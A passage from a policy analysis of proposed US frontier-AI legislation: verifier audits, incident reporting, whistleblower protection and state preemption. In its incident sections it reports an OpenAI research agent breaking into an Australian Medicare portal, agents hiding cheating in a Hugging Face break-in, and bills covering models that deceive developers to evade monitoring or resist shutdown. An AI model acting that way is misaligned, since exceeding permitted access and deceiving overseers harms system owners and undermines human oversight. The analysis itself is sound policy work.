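| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Licensed verifier hired by the developer | Recommendations, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
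| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator registered with Commerce | Request to a judge to halt the model if the risk is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary blocks the release |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Government withholds approval |

As Lau and colleagues report, Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would extend audits and disclosure to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with few people involved. Under the July text, IVOs would already assess catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The new requirements could bring in outsiders earlier, before automated research had produced a model capable of catastrophe. An auditor might check whether people had reviewed the changes an AI system made to its successor's training code.

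Other proposals would slow this kind of research as well as examine it. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also wants independent evaluators inside companies to have "employee-like access", so they could see problems as they arise instead of every six months.

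OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, and it could still oppose the emergency orders, the fines or the version Trahan finally introduces. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expressed this support at a roundtable with lawmakers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. As CBS described the measure, an independent organization would judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough, so OpenAI appears to accept auditors reviewing the protocols themselves as well as whether the company follows them.

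The other companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors voluntarily, but that does not commit them to supporting a law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute advocates requiring outside audits of all frontier developers, which would go further than the FRONTIER Act, the Associated Press reported.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would "retain" its IVO, which in practice means choosing it and probably paying it. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls payment by AI companies a conflict of interest in Anthropic's draft, and the same objection applies here. Forbidding payment that depends on the result removes only the most direct pressure, because a verifier would still know that it could lose the next contract over a harsh report.

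The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. An experiment published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013 found that auditors under this arrangement reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found 59% over it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

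The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The risk that a model will escape control is also harder to recheck than smoke, which a second inspector can measure with the same instrument. Even so, the result suggests that Congress should avoid letting developers choose their own verifiers if it can.

Credit ratings raise the same concern. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Conflicts of interest were part of the reason, but the agencies had also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

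Fathom responds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the license of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". The threat of revocation is an advantage over the old rating system. Competition is a weaker safeguard because verifiers would be competing for developers' business. Becker and Milbourn found in a 2011 paper that as a third agency, Fitch, took a larger share of the corporate ratings market, the two established agencies' ratings became more generous and less accurate at predicting default.

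Financial audits suggest how much supervision this might take. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen approved misleading accounts. An IVO with one or two clients would depend far more on each. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many of the riskier audits, so these figures overstate the failure rate for audits in general, but they show that problems persist after two decades of inspections.

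The July text does not stop a developer from interviewing several verifiers and hiring the most lenient, or from replacing one after a bad report. Public companies in the United States must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, along with any recent disagreements with the auditor. Congress could require the same of AI developers, or have the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar approach, in which a public board would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study and let regulators decide.

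As a safeguard, the bill would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If a different IVO did the assessment, it would resemble the rechecks in Gujarat. Regular, unpredictable checks would probably do more to discourage lenient reports than an annual GAO study.

### How many verifiers there could be

Five very large developers would together need at least ten IVO reports a year, on top of annual audits, and few organizations can do this work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a few small groups that do the strongest independent evaluations and depend on whatever access they can negotiate. It argues that licensing would give investors and researchers a reason to enter the field, and that funding CAISI alone would not solve the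 problem because the necessary tests do not yet exist.

Guaranteed access and paying clients could well help these groups grow. But the lack of tests is as much a problem for private verifiers as for CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation because its outside audits also relied on methods nobody had developed. Until those methods exist, a license could make a verifier's best guess seem more reliable than it is.

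Recruiting will also be hard. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Many of the people best qualified to examine a frontier model have therefore worked for a company that builds one, and may still own shares in it. A strict independence rule would exclude some of them, but a loose one would let people assess companies in which they have a large financial stake. A ban on verifiers holding shares in any frontier developer, with time to sell existing shares, would be easier to enforce than a general independence requirement.

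MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November would have the NSA review models before release, normally within 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but an IVO's recommendations would not delay a release.

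Even a private system needs government experts who can recognize poor work. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of some aircraft makers certify parts of their companies' designs on its behalf. Investigators found that the agency's engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of new flight-control software on the 737 MAX until after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people. FRONTIER Act verifiers would have to be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but the under secretary would still need staff who can judge a verifier's tests. The bill allows panels of experts to advise on licenses, which would help more with the initial decision than with supervising verifiers afterward.

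### Whether private bodies can hold this power

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and courts limit how far Congress can hand it to others, especially private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it allowed private coal boards to propose prices because a federal agency had the final say.

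The Court took a similar view in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company calculated how much telecommunications firms would need to pay into a federal subsidy fund, but the Federal Communications Commission made the final decision. The Court upheld the arrangement 6 to 3. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a horse racing law that let a private authority write safety rules the Federal Trade Commission could not freely change, and Congress soon gave the commission that power. The appeals court later objected to the authority's enforcement powers, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of the FCC case.

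The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably survive this kind of challenge. A verifier could examine a developer, criticize it and recommend changes, but only the government could license verifiers, seek fines or halt a model. Its weakest point is that each verifier would propose its own methods for judging adequacy, though this is easier to defend because the under secretary would have to approve those methods first.

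A law would be more vulnerable if it automatically kept a model off the market whenever the model failed an IVO's review. The MONITOR Act could avoid this problem by treating the verifier's findings as evidence and leaving the decision to an official. Congress could close the FRONTIER Act's enforcement gap in the same way, by letting the under secretary turn a verifier's recommendation into a binding order that the developer could challenge in court.

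## Reporting duties: model reports, incidents and whistleblowers

For about a year, the federal government required AI companies to report on their largest models. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

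The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about industries important to national defense. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company that had crossed the threshold, or expected to within six months, would notify the department and then have 30 days to answer its questions. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

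An executive order can therefore create a reporting duty within months, but the next president can revoke it in a day without Congress. The order also had only the powers granted by the law it relied on. Companies had to report any tests they ran but did not have to run any, and the maximum fine for willfully refusing to report was $10,000.

A statute can set larger penalties, and only Congress can repeal it, though an administration that dislikes it can still decline to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against this by letting state attorneys general sue developers themselves if they opt in to receive incident reports. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could sue it first and then proceed slowly.

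### Public reports at release

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, its results, and how far outsiders took part. A major change, such as releasing the model's weights, would require another report if it called for a new risk assessment. Because developers could publish the report at release, the public might not learn of an alarming result until the model was available.

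Only large developers would have to write a safety framework, and the report has to include assessments only if they were made under one. A smaller frontier developer without a framework could therefore publish a report that covers languages and intended uses but not catastrophic risk.

Developers could redact trade secrets, details of their safeguards or cybersecurity, and anything that would endanger public safety or national security if published. For example, a developer could remove the exact wording that testers used to get past a model's safeguards. The developer would have to describe the kind of information removed, justify the redaction, keep the original for five years and send an unredacted copy to the under secretary for AI security. A developer that releases a model to customers under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could delay publishing the report, but would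 still have to send it to the under secretary by the time it releases the model to those customers.

Another House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would have a commission write the transparency requirements within a year, after consulting NIST and others. The commission could revise these requirements more easily than Congress could amend a statute, but developers would not know what they had to publish until the commission finished.

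### Confidential reports

A model that a developer uses only internally would never trigger a release report, so the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the under secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. They would send one at least every three months, unless the under secretary agreed to another reasonable schedule. The under secretary would have to review each summary and limit access to staff who need the information, although state attorneys general who opted in would also receive it. Because the developer would write both the assessment and the summary, officials would need other evidence to check them, such as an independent verifier's report.

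Large developers would also have to register each year, pay a fee and, if privately held, name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The bill would bar an unregistered large developer from developing or operating a frontier model, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, which a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI could easily pay.

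### Incident reports

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

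The last category leaves out deception during a test designed to provoke it. The third has no definition and does not require any harm.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9477, would require reports on much more, including models' attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and attempts to steal model weights that had a credible chance of succeeding. It would also cover dangerous abilities that have not yet led to an incident, including help with weapons or cyberattacks and, in some cases, the ability to automate AI research. A near-miss would count if it posed a serious risk and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. Moran said the government needed this information to act quickly when something went wrong, PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers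 to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Developers designated by the commerce secretary |
| Recipient | Under secretary for AI security | Commerce secretary |
| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Faster reporting, on a schedule the secretary sets |
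| Notice to Congress | Anonymized annual report from 2028 | Within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe it happened. H.R. 9477 requires follow-up reports as the developer finds out more, while the FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports.

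Moran's bill gives developers more protection in return. Their reports would be exempt from public records requests, and nobody could use them as evidence against the company that filed them, except to enforce the reporting law. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently. This addresses the worry that an honest report would help the other side in a lawsuit. However, the bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer. An exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety might permit most of the important uses, but developers and regulators would probably argue over its limits. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no similar protection in the FRONTIER Act, which would send incident reports to state attorneys general, who could sue over late or missing reports.

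H.R. 9477 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026. In July it had one sponsor and no amendments, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The House Science Committee has considered a milder approach. Its page on *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary program, run by NIST, for collecting reports of AI flaws in a national database. A voluntary program may draw reports from outside researchers, but it lets companies withhold their most embarrassing failures.

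### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an experimental model that did not have all the safeguards on its public products. It gave the model research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

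Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released in the Australian parliament. The table also shows the deadlines under the two American bills, assuming that both were already in force and covered the breach, and that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, the date by which its security team had recorded it.

| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
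|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally |
| 15 August | FRONTIER Act report due |
| 19 August | H.R. 9477 report due |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

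If OpenAI had reported to the Commerce Department on 10 September, it would have been 26 days late under the FRONTIER Act, with a maximum penalty of about $26 million, and 22 days late under H.R. 9477, with a maximum penalty of about $44 million.

The breach probably would not count under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the model, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. Nobody stole its weights, the leaked statistics were far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI has not reported that the agent deceived it. The remaining criterion is loss of control. One could argue that OpenAI had lost control of the agent because it broke into a foreign government's system without the company's knowledge. OpenAI could answer that the agent was working on its assigned task and that staff could have stopped it at any time. The bill gives no guidance on which view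 is right.

H.R. 9477 fits the breach better because it covers attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". Its exception for behavior provoked by a test would not apply, since OpenAI had asked the agent to do research, not to hack. A lawyer might still argue that the wording covers only behavior that weakens the developer's control over the model. The bill would also apply only if the commerce secretary had designated the model or a category that included it. It is unclear from the bill whether a designation can cover a model still in training.

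Neither bill would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under both, the report goes to the Commerce Department, and the information-sharing clause in H.R. 9477 mentions only American agencies. The department might have warned the Australian government informally, but Congress could simply require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents break into.

Neither bill would have helped during the eight weeks before OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI found it because the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted a review of earlier training and evaluation runs. A company that never checked its logs could put off its reporting deadline indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents, which may encourage monitoring. Starting the deadline when a developer should have known of an incident would create a stronger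 incentive to monitor.

The first report was also wrong on at least one important point. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the items the model retrieved. OpenAI's first report was inaccurate even though the company had more time, which is a good argument for a short deadline followed by mandatory updates. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry on 6 October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

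Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. The company had told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, as KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If OpenAI can do that voluntarily, a 72-hour deadline seems practical for a company of its size.

### Protection for employees

Each of these reports depends on the company deciding it has something to report. An employee may disagree, but most private-sector workers have little protection if they warn the government about a model that is dangerous but lawful. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

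Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; U.S. Congress, 2025) would let employees report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, and could report it to their employer or the federal government. The bill permits disclosure but does not require it, so it sets no deadline. Companies could not force employees to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration.

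The standard of a "substantial and specific" danger comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The standard would help an engineer who discovered that a model could escape its test environment, even if the model had not yet hurt anyone. An employee who wanted to report the Medicare breach would have a weaker claim, because stolen statistics may not amount to a substantial danger. The employee could argue instead that the intrusion broke the federal hacking law, though that law may not cover an agent that acts on its own. The bill is also designed for reports to an employer or to American officials, so it might not protect someone who reported the breach to the Australian government.

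Trade secret law is another problem for employees. A 2016 federal law protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who disclosed test results about a dangerous but lawful model might not be protected. Congress could extend the 2016 law to cover disclosures that an AI whistleblower law protects.

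Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties but has not passed either chamber. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and 22 groups urged the chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley sought unanimous consent to pass the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bernie Sanders is expected to chair the health and labor committee in January, so a reintroduced version may have a better chance of a markup.

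In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the NDAA. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. With the Senate's version of the NDAA stalled, the protections would probably have to go into the compromise text.

The draft of the Great American AI Act had whistleblower protections, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But it would not stop a developer from firing an employee it identified as the source of a report.

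### Trade secrets, security and over-reporting

Developers have good reason to protect details that would help a competitor copy a model. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets a company submits to a regulator can be its property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But the Court held that no compensation was due for data Monsanto submitted after the law made clear that the government could disclose it. Congress can therefore avoid most of this risk by specifying in advance what officials may publish. The FRONTIER Act's redaction rules are generous to companies, perhaps too generous, because they cover "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could include much of what an outside researcher would want to examine.

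A collection of reports on how models fail would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies, and government records can be vulnerable. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans for chemical facilities, though CISA found no evidence that they took data. Under the FRONTIER Act, copies of incident reports could end up in dozens of state offices as well as the Commerce Department. Congress could reduce the danger by having developers describe a flaw without explaining how to exploit it, and letting officials inspect the most sensitive details on the company's premises.

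Over-reporting is a bigger problem for H.R. 9477 than for the FRONTIER Act. H.R. 9477 covers failed attempts at unauthorized access, such as when OpenAI's agents tried to bypass access controls at another Australian agency. A developer could find many such attempts across billions of training and evaluation runs. The bill also makes strong hacking ability reportable in itself, so a developer might have to report nearly every new frontier model.

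Companies may report too much when the penalty for missing a report is much greater than the cost of filing one. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in federal fiscal year 2023. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants looser rules, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of such reports. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so the Commerce Department would probably receive a manageable number of reports, but its staff could still miss a serious one among routine filings. The secretary could allow a monthly summary of minor attempts and keep the seven-day deadline for successful intrusions and serious near-misses.

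Aviation is a more encouraging example. Pilots and others send more than 100,000 confidential safety reports a year to a program run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, and the regulator generally cannot use the report to punish the person who filed it. This example supports the limits in H.R. 9477 on using reports against developers. But aviation regulators can still use what they learn to improve safety rules, and Moran's bill should make it equally clear that the Commerce Department can do the same.

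### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Developers could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

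A federal appeals court gave opponents of reporting duties a useful precedent in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California had required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and give them to the state on request. The court kept the requirement on hold because it probably violated the First Amendment by making businesses give opinions on a controversial subject. A reporting duty may therefore be open to a First Amendment challenge even if the reports are kept confidential.

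Incident reports are easier to defend in court. The date of a breach, the model involved and the files it opened are facts, and employers already have to report serious workplace injuries to the government. The FRONTIER Act's release reports are somewhat more open to challenge because developers must publish them, but they mainly disclose the results of assessments made under the developer's own framework. The quarterly summaries on internal use most resemble the California reports because the government would be asking for the developer's judgment about a danger. Congress could make the summaries easier to defend by asking for test results and records of how the company uses its models, and leaving officials to judge the risk. If a court still struck down the summaries, it could leave the incident reports in force.

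## State laws and the fight over federal preemption

A law California passed in 2025 already requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report some incidents. New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins. Much of the FRONTIER Act's wording closely matches these state laws, but Congress has not decided whether a federal law should replace them.

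### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

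New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely but has a shorter deadline for incident reports. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could expand some duties without another legislative vote.

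Illinois added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the Republican leaders of both chambers were among its sponsors.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
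|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
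| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and those penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the penalty sections set no fine if they don't.

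The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether a large developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and to assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, under the same conflict-of-interest rules as the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. Both audits mainly test whether a company followed its own plan.

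The state laws also define critical safety incidents more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of any of the three laws. The Medicare portal breach in Australia would probably not count either.

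The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because California's law was already in force. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI's agents had hidden their cheating, and California's law covers deception in the same terms as the FRONTIER Act. The law has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which might not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

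In September 2026, California turned its attention to AI auditors with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, much like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither early version required frontier developers to undergo audits, so the bills would have done more to organize the market for audits than to create demand for them.

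### Utah's failed bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed similar duties in Utah. His bill, HB 286, used the same compute threshold and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. If a developer's chatbot had a million monthly users and minors were likely to access it, the developer would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

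HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The White House named no change that would have satisfied it, at least in the part of the letter made public. The letter came from the senators' own party and very likely helped to stop the bill, though other objections may also have mattered.

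After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary cannot show that Utah's Republicans wanted his AI bill, but the win may make other legislators less afraid to support one. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, who says he withdrew HB 286, plans to bring it back in the coming session.

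### From the moratorium to a federal floor

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a preemption clause that displaces state laws on a subject even when a company could obey both. For many Republicans and technology companies, such a clause is the main reason to accept federal duties. Without it, states could keep adding their own requirements, and a federal testing law would be one more set of rules for companies to follow. Some Democrats also value uniformity. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democrat Scott Peters praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

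Congress first considered preemption in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget reconciliation bill, with no federal safety duties to replace them. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote showed that the Senate would not pass that version, but the count exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

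Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left for purposes other than building networks. The order could pressure states, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

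The task force needs a legal argument that existing federal law or the Constitution forbids a state's rules. It could argue that a state law places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Most pork sold in California crosses state lines, as almost every frontier model does, so interstate reach alone may not be enough to defeat a state AI law.

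In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has a strong case against this statement because a policy statement does not have the force of law.

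Legal pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

Under the discussion draft of June 2026, companies would take on federal duties, and in exchange states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies used the models. The draft also included $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

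According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws and preempt others, including a California law on disclosing training data. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between the two. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the proposal from industry, civil society and labor groups.

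Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate deployers and users, and set rules for their own purchases. Whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas, so those in California and Illinois would have a good chance of surviving. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no three-year limit.

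On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, which would leave stronger state laws in force. Republicans and companies would get less of the uniformity they wanted in exchange for accepting the new duties.

### How each version would affect Illinois's audits

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $800 million last year and spent $600 million on AI development over the past three years. From 2028, Illinois would require it to hire an auditor every year.

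Under the full preemption in the June draft, Illinois probably could not have enforced its audit requirement for three years. The company could have argued that auditing how developers assess and manage risk is a way of regulating model development. The company would probably have needed a federal audit instead, because the draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as Illinois. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so if the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, Illinois could have enforced its own requirement from January 2030.

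Section 9(b) would probably block the Illinois audit too, because it covers third-party auditing and Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of its targets. But the FRONTIER Act would not require this company to have a federal audit, because it has spent less than $1 billion on AI, so it would go from an annual audit to none. Congress could avoid this by lowering the spending threshold, or by preempting state audits only for companies that must have a federal one.

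Illinois would have one good argument for keeping its audit requirement. Section 9(b) restricts "new" obligations, and Illinois imposed this one before any federal law existed. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a court could give more weight to the statute's wording. If Illinois won, it could keep the current requirement but might be unable to strengthen it, for example by making auditors judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

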